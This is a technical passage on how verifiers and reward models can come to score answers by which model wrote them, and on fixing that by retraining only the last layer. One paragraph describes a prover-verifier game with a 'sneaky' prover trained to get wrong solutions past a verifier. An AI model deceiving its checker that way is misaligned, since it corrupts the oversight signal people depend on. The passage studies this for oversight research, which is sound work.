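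The columns provide better evidence that the training source matters. On strong models' responses, judges trained on strong models' responses did better than judges trained on weak models' responses in all nine combinations, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. On weak models' responses, they ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. On a second dataset, which covers many subjects, they again did better on strong models' responses, by 1.3 to 4.4 points.

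None of this is evidence of a source shortcut, because both responses in every pair came from the same model, so the source couldn't indicate which one was correct. Singh and colleagues chose this design to stop judges from relying on stylistic differences between models. The judges may instead have learned to spot the mistakes that weak models make, a skill that transferred poorly to the mistakes of strong models.

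The accuracy gap between two test sets can shrink because a judge gets worse on one of them. Singh and colleagues gave some judges trained on weak models an extra round of training on strong models' responses. For one 8-billion-parameter judge, the gap shrank from 1.6 points to 0.4 because its accuracy on weak models' responses fell from 56.4% to 55.3%. Its accuracy on strong models' responses hardly changed, going from 54.9% to 54.8%.

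New questions can lower a verifier's score more than new source models do. One judge trained on strong models' responses scored 81.3% on new responses to questions from its training data, but 71.1% on questions it hadn't seen. If the first test set shares questions with the training data and the second doesn't, the verifier's score could drop 10 points for reasons unrelated to the source model.

### Other changes that resemble the shortcut

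Two datasets seldom differ only in how accurate each source model is; one may also contain harder problems. *Variation in Verification* sorted problems by how often 15 models solved them and found that verifiers accepted correct answers less often as problems became harder. Their ability to reject wrong answers showed no consistent trend. The verifiers often seemed to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so their own mistakes could make them reject correct answers.

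A developer can control for difficulty by using the same problems for every source model. To measure how well verifiers caught errors, *Variation in Verification* kept only problems that every model got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. It then took one wrong answer per model and problem, so that every model counted equally. Conclusions from such a comparison apply only to the kinds of problems that were kept. Singh and colleagues needed a correct and an incorrect response from the same model to each question, and only 36% to 65% of the mathematics questions qualified, depending on the model. This requirement excluded many hard questions for weak models, which never answered them correctly, and many easy questions for strong models, which never answered them incorrectly.

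Answer length may vary with the source model. A verifier that scores long answers higher will do worse on a dataset where the weaker model writes more, even if it can't recognise either model in any other way. The developer can test for this by comparing correct and incorrect answers of similar length. If the drop in performance disappears, length was probably the cue. Long answers can also exceed the verifier's input limit, which cuts off the conclusion. The developer can check for this by raising the limit and repeating the test. In Verma's study of fake-news detection, doubling the limit from 256 to 512 tokens changed F1 only from 0.9993 to 0.9994, so truncation wasn't affecting that result.

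Grading errors weaken the apparent ranking. If correct and incorrect answers are equally common and the grader gives a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each the wrong label at random, the measured AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

With 10% wrong labels, a true AUROC of 0.75 becomes 0.70. A developer who used a stricter grader for the first dataset than for the second could mistake this drop for a sign of a shortcut. Grading both datasets the same way removes that difference. Checking a sample from each group by hand also helps, because graders don't always make errors at random. If a grader can't parse the format of B's final answers, it will mark many of B's correct answers wrong, and the verifier will appear to score B too generously.

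The hardest alternative to the shortcut to rule out is that verifiers are actually worse at detecting stronger models' errors. In *Variation in Verification*, a 72-billion-parameter verifier rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Most verifiers accepted over 70% of correct answers from nearly all models, and the rate approached 100% for the strongest models. A verifier that gave answers higher scores for coming from a strong model could produce the same pattern.

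These verdicts were simply "correct" or "incorrect", which makes the two explanations difficult to separate. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of a weak model's correct answers and rejects 68% of its wrong ones. If its underlying scores are normally distributed with equal spread for right and wrong answers, adding a constant bonus to the stronger model's scores could change those rates to 99.7% and 17% while the AUROC stayed at 0.89. A loss of ability would lower the AUROC for the stronger model. The control is therefore to record numerical scores and calculate the AUROC separately for each source model on the same problems.

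In the case studies in *Variation in Verification*, strong models' wrong solutions were internally consistent, carrying an early mistake through to the end. This suggests that verifiers were truly less able to detect the errors. The verifiers were general-purpose models that followed a prompt and were not trained on a pool of graded answers. They therefore could not have learned each source model's accuracy from such a pool, although they could have picked up a preference elsewhere. The study shows that verification depends on which model wrote the answer, but it does not identify a source shortcut.

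### Publisher style and changes of topic

A change of topic can lower a verifier's accuracy, such as when a verifier trained on algebra has to judge geometry. The simplest control is to keep the same mix of topics in both datasets. If that isn't possible, the developer can train a second verifier on the same topics as the first, using data where the source doesn't predict correctness. A new topic should lower the accuracy of both verifiers, so any extra loss by the original suggests that it relies on the source.

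Verma's audit shows how hard it is to separate topic from source after the data have been collected. The dataset had 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. No publisher contributed to both classes, so a classifier could learn to recognise the publisher's style instead of judging whether an article was true. Verma removed Reuters' name and duplicate articles, then trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, and a linear classifier that used word frequencies. Both had an AUROC above 0.999 on a random test split.

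Verma then trained the linear classifier and the transformer on US politics and other domestic topics and tested them mainly on world news and government news. Average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks fake articles above genuine ones, fell by 5.2 points for the linear classifier and 12.9 points for the transformer. The transformer scored below the linear classifier in each of five training runs. Average precision tends to fall when the class of interest becomes rarer, and fake articles made up 46% of the random test split but only 12% of the new one, so AUROC is a safer comparison. The transformer, the more capable network, also lost more AUROC, falling to 0.946 on average, while the linear classifier fell to 0.987.

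In the main run, the transformer had an F1 of 0.9995 on held-out articles from the training topics but only 0.26 on the new topics, where it labelled almost everything fake. Testing only on the training topics would therefore have missed the failure. Much of the drop came from a poor cut-off, since the best possible cut-off would have given an F1 of 0.80 on the new topics.

All the genuine articles in both halves came from Reuters, so the split didn't test unseen sources as a leave-one-source-out design would. A classifier that perfectly recognised the agency's style could have kept a perfect score. Verma acknowledges that the split changed topic, sub-publication and time of collection together. The transformer's larger drop in performance shows that it relied more on cues that didn't carry over, but those cues could have been tied to topic as well as to publisher.

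Verma also tested the classifiers on 1,267 statements from LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements. The classifiers' AUROCs fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, and none was as accurate as a rule that called every statement true. The publisher's style could no longer help, so a classifier that relied on it would be expected to score near chance. But the statements averaged only 18 words, compared with 415 for the articles, and are hard to check without outside information, so a classifier that had learned real signs of falsehood in long articles might fail on them too.

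The classifier's word weights are more direct evidence that it relied on style rather than truth. Among the words that most strongly indicated a genuine article were "said" and the names of weekdays, which are common in agency reports. Words such as "video" and "featured" indicated a fake one. Removing the 1,000 most heavily weighted words lowered a linear classifier's F1 only from 0.981 to 0.926, so stylistic cues were spread throughout the text. Verma would have needed true and false articles from the same publisher to measure how well the classifiers could perform without those cues.

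## How last-layer retraining works

If tests show that a verifier relies on the source model, the easiest part to change is its final layer, which a developer can refit in minutes. Refitting helps only if the earlier layers encode information about correctness that the final layer underuses.

### The hypothesis

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that ordinary training usually produces useful features as well as spurious ones, and that models fail mainly because the final layer gives the spurious ones too much weight.

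Their first evidence came from testing networks on Waterbirds, using both ordinary images and images of the same kinds of bird against plain grey. When the background had matched the bird in 95% of training images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary images and 93.7% on grey ones. When the background had always matched, it was 38.4% and 94%. A network trained on balanced backgrounds reached 94.7% on the grey images, so learning the background shortcut had barely impaired the other networks' ability to recognise birds.

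They also found that a network's raw output for a whole image was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A weighted sum $w \cdot h$ would behave this way if different features encoded the bird and the background. In that case, new weights could suppress the background features and keep the bird features.

Tests on artificial images showed limits to the hypothesis. The top half of each image was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was a harder picture that determined the label. When the top digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only that digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear classifier trained on the frozen features could still identify the lower picture if it was another digit or an item of clothing. It did poorly on cars and trucks, where the features were about as useful as those of a network trained only on the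 top digits, which gave 61.4% accuracy. When the top digit predicted the label 99% of the time, a classifier trained on the features could reach nearly the best possible accuracy for all three kinds of lower picture.

A pool in which the weaker model is sometimes right resembles the 99% case, while preference pairs that always favour the larger model resemble the perfect-correlation case. The difference in difficulty between recognising a model's style and checking a proof is probably also larger than the difference between recognising digits and recognising vehicles.

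### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues called their method deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has six steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze the feature extractor and discard the final layer.
3. Take held-out examples with known groups. Keep all of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Compute the features of these examples, and rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
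5. Fit a new final layer from scratch, using logistic regression with a penalty on large weights.
6. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times, and average the weights.

For a verifier, the fifth step minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(c_i,\ \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)\big) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where $L$ is the binary cross-entropy, $b$ is the constant term and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This form of penalty, called $\ell_1$, drives many weights to exactly zero. The developer chooses $\lambda$ by fitting on half of the held-out data and measuring worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refits on all of it.

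The original tests used four benchmarks. Besides Waterbirds, these were CelebA (recognising blond hair, which is much more common among the women in the photographs), MultiNLI (deciding how two sentences relate, where negation words suggest contradiction) and CivilComments (detecting toxic comments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims or women suggest toxicity). The leading method at the time was group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), from Sagawa and colleagues, which trains the whole network to reduce the loss on its worst group. The table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy:

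| Benchmark | Ordinary training | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

DFR roughly matched Group DRO on three benchmarks and trailed it on MultiNLI. It needed group labels only for the held-out data, while Group DRO needed them for the whole training set as well. Average accuracy fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. That average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

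Worst-group accuracy depends on the choice of examples, the penalty and the averaging of fits. On CivilComments, refitting on balanced examples from the training set raised it only to 58.0%, compared with 70.1% for held-out examples. The network has already fitted its training examples, including the rare ones, so their features differ from those of new examples in the same group. The penalty matters because the balanced set is small. Waterbirds provided about 500 examples for 2,048 features, and without the penalty worst-group accuracy dropped from 92.9% to 87.7%. On CelebA, a single fit gave 85%, and averaging three fits gave 88.6%.

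Retraining the last block of layers on the same small set, instead of only the last layer, lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.1% to 90.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 83.0% on CelebA.

However, a new final layer can only reweight existing features. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a network that tended to classify objects by texture. When shape and texture conflicted, it classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images gave 81.4%.

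### Balancing a verifier's data

For a verifier, the groups are combinations of source model and correctness. Suppose a developer holds out a second pool with the same make-up as the earlier one: 400 correct and 100 incorrect answers from model A, and 100 correct and 400 incorrect from model B. The smallest groups have 100 answers, so the balanced set takes 100 from each of the four groups and leaves out the other 600 answers. As in the detection tests, the held-out answers should be to problems the verifier hasn't seen.

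With more source models, the smallest group can become very small. If one of eight models gets 98% of 500 problems right, it has only 10 incorrect answers, and an equal draw from all 16 groups leaves 160 answers for training on several thousand features. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, avoided discarding data by drawing each training batch evenly from the groups, so examples from small groups appear more often. Their results were close to the original DFR's. This method would still reuse the same ten incorrect answers, so collecting more is safer.

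Full balance is also stricter than necessary. The source stops predicting correctness once every source model has the same share of correct answers, even if some models contribute more answers than others. If model A is better at mathematics and model B at code, the shares have to be equal within each subject.

Balancing the sources does not remove other shortcuts. If the features encode how hard a problem is, difficulty will still predict correctness in the balanced set, and the new layer will use it. Pairing a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model to the same problem removes both the source and difficulty cues, although fewer problems qualify.

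### A worked example

This example uses the earlier verifier, which has a source feature and a content feature, each $+1$ or $-1$. The content feature, here called the quality feature, now agrees with the true label 70% of the time instead of 60%, for both models and both labels.

A makes up 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones. Because the two features are independent within each label, ordinary training on this pool gives

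$$w_{\text{source}} = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.386, \qquad w_{\text{quality}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.847$$

The source weight is larger, so the source determines every verdict. The verifier accepts an answer from A even if it looks unsound, with a score of $1.386 - 0.847 = 0.539$ (probability 0.63), and rejects an answer from B even if it looks sound, with a score of $-0.539$ (probability 0.37).

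In the balanced set, half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones come from A, so the source weight becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. The quality feature is equally reliable in every group, so balancing leaves its weight at 0.847. These weights are calculated without the penalty, which would shrink the quality weight somewhat.

| Measure | Original layer | Retrained layer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original mix | 80% | 70% |
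| Accuracy when B is the stronger model | 20% | 70% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 70% |
| Pooled AUROC on the original mix | 0.864 | 0.70 |
| Within-source AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The retrained layer is right 70% of the time in each of the four groups, so its accuracy no longer depends on how the groups are mixed. It does worse than the original layer on the original mix, because the source was informative there. If A and B contribute the same number of answers, the original layer is more accurate only when A's accuracy exceeds B's by more than 40 percentage points.

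A developer who knows which model wrote each answer can recover the lost accuracy. Adding $\ln 4$ to the retrained scores of A's answers and subtracting it from those of B's reproduces the original scores exactly.

Retraining doesn't change the within-source AUROC, because a perfectly recognised source never affected how the verifier ranked one model's answers. Best-of-N selection from a single model would therefore return the same answer before and after retraining. The retrained layer improves verdicts at a fixed cut-off and comparisons between models whose relative accuracy has changed.

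The source weight reaches exactly zero only because the quality feature is equally reliable for both models. Suppose half of A's incorrect answers look sound, compared with 30% of B's, as might happen if a stronger model makes subtler mistakes. In the balanced set, an answer that looks sound is correct 58% of the time if it comes from A and 70% if from B. The new layer would give A a negative weight to correct for its more convincing errors. A nonzero source weight after balancing therefore does not prove that the method has failed.

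### When style varies within a source

Real verifiers detect the source through style, and a model's style varies from answer to answer. Suppose we replace the source feature with a style feature that is $+1$ for 90% of A's answers and 10% of B's, whether or not they are correct. It is then $+1$ for 74% of the correct answers in the original pool and 26% of the incorrect ones, so its weight is $\ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.046$, which is still larger than the weight on quality.

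Because the verifier now identifies the source imperfectly, the style feature also distorts the ranking of one model's answers. The original layer's within-source AUROC is 0.664. Balancing gives style a weight of zero and raises this to the 0.70 that the quality feature can provide. In this case, last-layer retraining would also improve best-of-N selection from a single model.

A style feature that predicts correctness within a source keeps some weight after balancing. If 90% of A's correct answers have A's usual style but only 70% of its incorrect ones do, the balanced fit gives style a small positive weight of about 0.20. This correlation might be useful evidence, for instance if A writes more hesitantly when it is wrong, or it might be another accident of the data. Balancing by source model can't distinguish the two.

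### Reward models and pairs

When the same model wrote both responses in a pair, any bonus a reward model gives for the source cancels. The gradient of the loss with respect to the source weight is then zero, so same-source pairs don't determine that weight.

The result depends on the layer's starting weights. If the developer fine-tunes the old layer on same-source pairs without a penalty, the source weight stays at 1.386, and the reward model still favours A when it compares responses from different models. If the developer starts from zero, as DFR does, the source weight stays at zero. A penalty that pulls weights toward zero brings the source weight to zero from any starting point.

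Style differs slightly even between two responses from one model, so the retrained layer can still give style some weight. The developer should rescale the features of individual responses before taking differences. Rescaling the differences instead would magnify features that hardly vary between responses from the same model, and the penalty would no longer limit their influence.

Adding pairs whose responses come from different sources determines the source weight directly, provided that A's response wins as often as B's. The source difference is then $+2$ in half of these pairs and $-2$ in the other half, so the best weight is zero if the quality feature is equally reliable for both models.

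Training on cross-source pairs without balancing them produces the same shortcut that a verifier learns. If A and B both answer 1,000 problems and make independent errors, A is right and B wrong on about 640, and the reverse is true on about 40. The ratio is 16 to 1, so the fitted source weight satisfies $2w = \ln 16$, which again gives $w = 1.386$. Collecting 100 pairs in which B wins would take about 2,500 problems. If the larger model's answer is always the preferred one in the preference data, there are no reverse pairs, so people or a judge would have to label new ones.

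Kirichenko and colleagues tested only classifiers, so the argument for using DFR on pairs rests on this algebra.

### Generative verifiers

In a generative verifier, refitting the last layer's rows for "Yes" and "No" would also change how likely the model is to write those words elsewhere. It is simpler to leave those rows unchanged and fit a separate weight vector $w$ and bias $b$ to the features $h$ at the position just before the verdict. The new score $w \cdot h + b$ replaces the log-odds of "Yes" against "No".

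If the verifier gives its verdict immediately, last-layer retraining works the same way as for an ordinary verifier. If it writes out a check first, the developer has to generate a check for every answer in the balanced set and take the features from the end of the check. By then, a source preference may already have affected the check. The new layer can reduce the weight on remaining traces of the source, but it can't detect an error that is missing from the check.

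### Variants that need few or no group labels

Developers who sample answers themselves usually record which model wrote each one, so group labels take little extra work. Datasets from elsewhere may lack this record. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes labelling groups by hand as often infeasible. If part of the data has source labels, a developer can train a source classifier on that part and use it to label the rest. Sun and colleagues' high accuracy suggests this would work well for unrelated models, and less well for different sizes of one model.

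LaBonte and colleagues tested a version of last-layer retraining that balances only the classes. They also proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which fine-tunes the old layer on a small set of informative held-out examples. In its best version, these are the examples on which the trained network disagrees with a copy saved earlier in training. SELF needs correctness labels only for those examples, sometimes as few as 20, which would matter for a verifier if grading required an expert. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

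| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced classes | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer, balanced classes | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR, balanced groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The CivilComments figures use four broad groups, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

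Class balancing alone would not change the two-source pool, which already has 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, so the refitted layer would learn the same source weight of 1.386. Of the four benchmarks, only MultiNLI started with balanced classes, and class-balanced retraining did worse there than ordinary training. The strong result on Waterbirds is less impressive than it looks because the held-out images in each class were already split evenly between land and water.

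SELF can also select examples that the network misclassifies. In the worked example, these would be A's 100 incorrect answers and B's 100 correct ones. The source still predicts the label perfectly in this set, but the correlation is reversed, so if fine-tuning continued for long enough, the layer would learn to classify B's answers as correct and A's as incorrect.

Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, kept all the held-out examples and gave more weight to those that the original network predicted poorly. Their method, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), trains the network on 80% of the data and refits the last layer on the other 20%, with weights

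$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{c_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i}$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the original network's probability for the true label, $\beta_{c_i}$ corrects for unequal class sizes, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method upweights poorly predicted examples. On Waterbirds, the groups' shares of the training data ranged from 1% to 73%, and a $\gamma$ of 4.4 brought their shares of the total weight to between 15% and 31%. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) also refits only the last layer without group labels, but resamples examples according to their loss.

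In the worked example, a $\gamma$ of about 2.6 would balance the four groups and bring the source weight to zero. But the original layer also does worse on answers whose quality feature is misleading, so AFR upweights those answers too. In the reweighted data, the quality feature agrees with the label only 54% of the time, and the layer's weight on it drops from 0.847 to about 0.14. The ranking and the verdicts are the same as with DFR, but the scores all lie between 0.46 and 0.54 and are of little use as probabilities.

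This calculation leaves out AFR's penalty, which pulls the new layer toward the old one to protect accuracy on the common groups. For a reward model trained on same-source pairs, that penalty would keep the source weight at its old value. AFR and SELF also still need some group labels to choose their settings.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead generates the group labels automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false. The method keeps patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and the method keeps the pattern only if the classifier's prediction shifts. Crossing each remaining pattern with the labels gives the groups for DFR.

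On CivilComments, retraining the last layer on the mined groups raised one classifier's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and another's from 55.7% to 72.1%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached a comparable 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. On sentence-relation tasks such as MultiNLI, retraining only the last layer on the mined groups was no better than ordinary training.

The editing step matters because a pattern can predict the label without being a shortcut. In film reviews, words such as "terrible" predict a negative label because they express the opinion the classifier is meant to detect. Removing them while preserving the meaning hardly changed the classifier's predictions, so the method rejected as shortcuts all 13 patterns it tested on two sets of reviews.

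Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for patterns in *RewardBench 2*, but did not test or correct a reward model. In its mathematics section, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" strongly predicted the chosen response. A stock phrase like this could be typical of one source model, and a short program can detect it. But they acknowledge that such programs can't capture style in general, so mined groups would miss much of what identifies a source model.

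## Does last-layer retraining remove the dependence and keep real discrimination?

No published experiment appears to test this directly. A direct test would refit the last layer of a verifier or reward model, trained on answers from several source models, using source-balanced data. It would measure how much the scores depend on the source, and how well they rank answers from the same model, before and after refitting. The available evidence comes from image and text classifiers, and from reward models that researchers corrected for other biases.

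*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) is the nearest case among verifiers. It trains a verifier alongside two language models, a "helpful" prover rewarded for correct solutions and a "sneaky" one rewarded for incorrect ones. After the first round, the verifier trains on solutions from both provers, so which prover wrote a solution is a strong predictor of its label. An appendix argues that if the provers write in recognisably different formats, the verifier will probably learn the formats instead of learning to judge correctness in general. It advises designers to check whether the game makes the provers diverge early. This supports the concern about source shortcuts but doesn't show whether retraining the last layer would remove them.

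### Removal and preservation

Removal means that, among answers with the same label $c$, the score $s$ no longer depends on the source model $m$:

$$P(s \mid m, c) = P(s \mid c)$$

Removal should also hold for source models that appear in neither the training data nor the refitting data. Preservation means that within-source AUROC and best-of-N accuracy don't fall. A result on either one means little alone, because a scorer that gives every answer 0.5 achieves removal and an unchanged scorer achieves preservation.

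Requiring wrong answers from different models to receive equal scores is slightly too strict. If a stronger model makes subtler mistakes, even a verifier that judges only content will score them higher than a weaker model's mistakes. It is fairer to compare the gap that remains after last-layer retraining with the gap from a verifier whose whole network was trained on source-balanced data.

The dependence is harder to remove for source models that are missing from the retraining data. Refitting on balanced answers from models A and B removes any benefit from features that distinguish A from B. It does little to constrain a feature that barely varies between A and B but takes an unusual value in model C's writing. That feature can keep an arbitrary weight, which will make C's scores too high or too low.

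A fall in pooled accuracy or pooled AUROC isn't necessarily harmful. In the worked example above, balancing lowered the pooled AUROC but left the within-source AUROC at 0.70. The entire fall came from pairs of answers from different sources, where the verifier no longer gained from the fact that A is usually right. A fall in within-source AUROC would be a real loss, because the verifier would be worse at separating right from wrong answers from the same source.

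Last-layer retraining can remove the verifier's dependence on the source model and keep its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but only if three conditions hold. The features must still contain evidence about correctness, a weighted sum of the features must be able to separate that evidence from traces of the source, and the rare groups must have enough examples to estimate the right weights.

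### How much the features lose

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of a shortcut's damage lies in each part of an image classifier. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. In CIFAR-10, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each image as the spurious cue. For each task, they built a clean dataset, in which the cue was unrelated to the label, and a skewed one, in which the cue almost always matched it. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer, trained some blocks on clean data and others on skewed data, and tested every network on clean images.

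They concluded that no single block accounts for the shortcut. Early blocks mostly encode the spurious cue, while later ones mostly forget features that would be useful on clean data. This sounds discouraging for last-layer retraining, but one of their measurements is more favourable. It gives the share of the added error that disappears when only the last layer learns from clean data:

$$R = \frac{\text{error}(\text{all skewed}) - \text{error}(\text{skewed features, clean last layer})}{\text{error}(\text{all skewed}) - \text{error}(\text{all clean})}$$

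Across three tasks and four network designs, $R$ ranged from 67% to 88% at the stronger of two levels of skew. For example, skewed training raised one network's error on Waterbirds from 2.1% to 18.2%. A clean last layer removed 67% of that increase, leaving an error of about 7.4%.

A new last layer couldn't remove the remaining 12% to 33% of the added error. Most of that came from the block just before the last layer. When that block and the last layer were both trained on clean data, 92% to 99% of the added error disappeared. But retraining a whole block takes more data, and on their small balanced sets, Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results from doing so than from refitting the last layer alone.

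The opposite experiment shows that the last layer doesn't create the shortcut on its own. When the features came from clean training and only the last layer was trained on skewed data, that layer produced less than 1% of the added error on CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, though up to 17.5% on CelebA. A skewed last layer evidently does most harm when the features already make the cue easy to use. This is probably true of scorers, since an ordinary language model's features already identify the source.

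These figures are optimistic for DFR because Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the clean last layer throughout, on a clean version of the full training set, while DFR fits it afterwards on a small balanced set. The last layer's share of the added error was also smaller under weaker skew. For a small image transformer on CIFAR-10, it was 81% when they replaced 127 of every 128 images with skewed versions, and 64% when they replaced 15 of every 16. But the weaker skew added less error overall, so a clean last layer left 1.9 points of added error, compared with 2.7 under the stronger skew.

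The useful features may also be easier to find in an earlier layer. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) trained error predictors on the frozen features of CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter language model for code. Of the eight layers it tested, layer 27 gave the best results, ahead of the last layer, 31. The paper did not fine-tune CodeLlama as a scorer, so the best depth could differ in a real verifier. A developer can check this with little compute by fitting a balanced linear layer at several depths and keeping the one with the highest within-source AUROC on new problems.

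### When features mix source and quality

Evidence about correctness can survive in the features and still be hard to separate from the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. The network had to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. Nearly half of the benign images showed a coloured patch on the patient's skin and no malignant image did, so a patch always meant "benign" in training. To supply the missing group, the team pasted patches onto 60 malignant images for refitting and 479 for testing. The table gives mean accuracy over five runs:

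| Group | Ordinary training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a 21-point gain in accuracy for malignant lesions without a patch, the group that originally did worst. But after refitting, benign lesions without a patch became the worst group, at 77.7%, so worst-group accuracy as defined here rose by only 13 points.

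Much of the change looks like a shift in the cut-off. In images without a patch, the refitted network called more lesions malignant, which raised accuracy on malignant lesions and lowered it on benign ones. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, these accuracies imply an AUROC of about 0.92 before refitting and 0.90 after, so the network's ability to tell the two kinds of lesion apart barely changed. One would expect such a shift because the training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, while the balanced set had equal numbers.

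To check removal, we can compare accuracy with and without the spurious cue among images with the same label. The team also ran DFR on Waterbirds. These differences follow from the accuracies it reports:

| Images | Gap before DFR | Gap after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 13.1 points | 4.2 points |
| Waterbirds | 23.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Benign lesions | 5.7 points | 18.1 points |
| Malignant lesions | 0.6 points | 12.8 points |

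On Waterbirds, refitting removed most of the dependence on background. On the lesions, it made the verdicts depend more on the patch, and a patch now made the correct verdict more likely in both classes. This may be because pasted patches look different from real ones, which would let the new layer recognise the artificial malignant images. Images with real patches could also be easier to classify for other reasons. Either way, the same thing could happen to a verifier if a developer fills a rare group with artificial answers, for instance by inserting errors into a strong model's correct solutions, because the new layer might learn to detect the insertions.

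Le and colleagues also examined which features DFR kept. It set 96% of the final-layer weights to zero for the lesions and 65% for Waterbirds. Some of the discarded features responded only to patches. Some of the retained features responded only to the lesion, and others responded to both. Maps of the image regions behind each verdict showed that the patch still contributed in some cases. The team presented selected images without counts and cautions that such maps may be inaccurate.

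*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off. If one feature carries both useful and spurious information, DFR must either keep both or lose both. But a mixed feature isn't always fatal, because a linear layer can combine it with others. Let $q$ be the quality of an answer and $m$ its source, each $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose one feature is $h_1 = q + m$ and another is $h_2 = m$. Then

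$$w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 = w_1 q + (w_1 + w_2)\,m$$

Setting $w_2 = -w_1$ cancels the source and leaves the quality intact. The trade-off is unavoidable only if no other combination of features can cancel the source.

Le and colleagues found a more troublesome kind of feature, which responded to the lesion when there was no patch but switched to the patch when one appeared. Subtracting a patch signal can't restore information about the lesion that the feature no longer contains. The equivalent in a verifier would be a feature that responds to errors in B's writing but not to errors in text that looks like A's. Reweighting that feature would not help the verifier find A's mistakes.

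*Deep Attention Reweighting* tries to avoid the problem by intervening before the information mixes. Many image networks average their features over the whole picture just before the last layer. The method replaces this average with an attention step, which can weight some regions more than others, and retrains that step together with the last layer. This relies on an object and its background occupying different parts of the picture. A mathematical error may be in one line of a solution, but traces of the source run through the whole text, including that line, so attention might not separate the error from the source as well.

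### Results on text classifiers

The UNMASK experiments by Ravuru and Srivastava test DFR on text, which is closer to a scorer's input. They used two pretrained text encoders, BERT and RoBERTa. On CivilComments, they compared DFR with fine-tuning the whole network on the same automatically mined groups, and with LEACE, a method that deletes chosen directions from the features. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

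| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| DFR | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| LEACE | 65.4% | 64.6% |

DFR did at least as well as fine-tuning the whole network, so the frozen features evidently contained enough information to improve accuracy on the rare groups substantially. For BERT, average accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. But accuracy on the worst group was still 19 points below the average, compared with 34 points before. The shortcut may not be the only cause of that gap, because the comments in the worst group may also be harder.

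Results were much worse on MultiNLI, where models classify how two sentences relate. DFR lowered BERT's ordinary test accuracy by 3.4 points and its worst-group accuracy fell sharply, while RoBERTa was little affected. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new layer on frozen features can't reweight sentence patterns that are spread across three classes. Other corrections did better, including one that trains the network alongside a deliberately biased model. It raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a test that penalizes judging sentences by their shared words.

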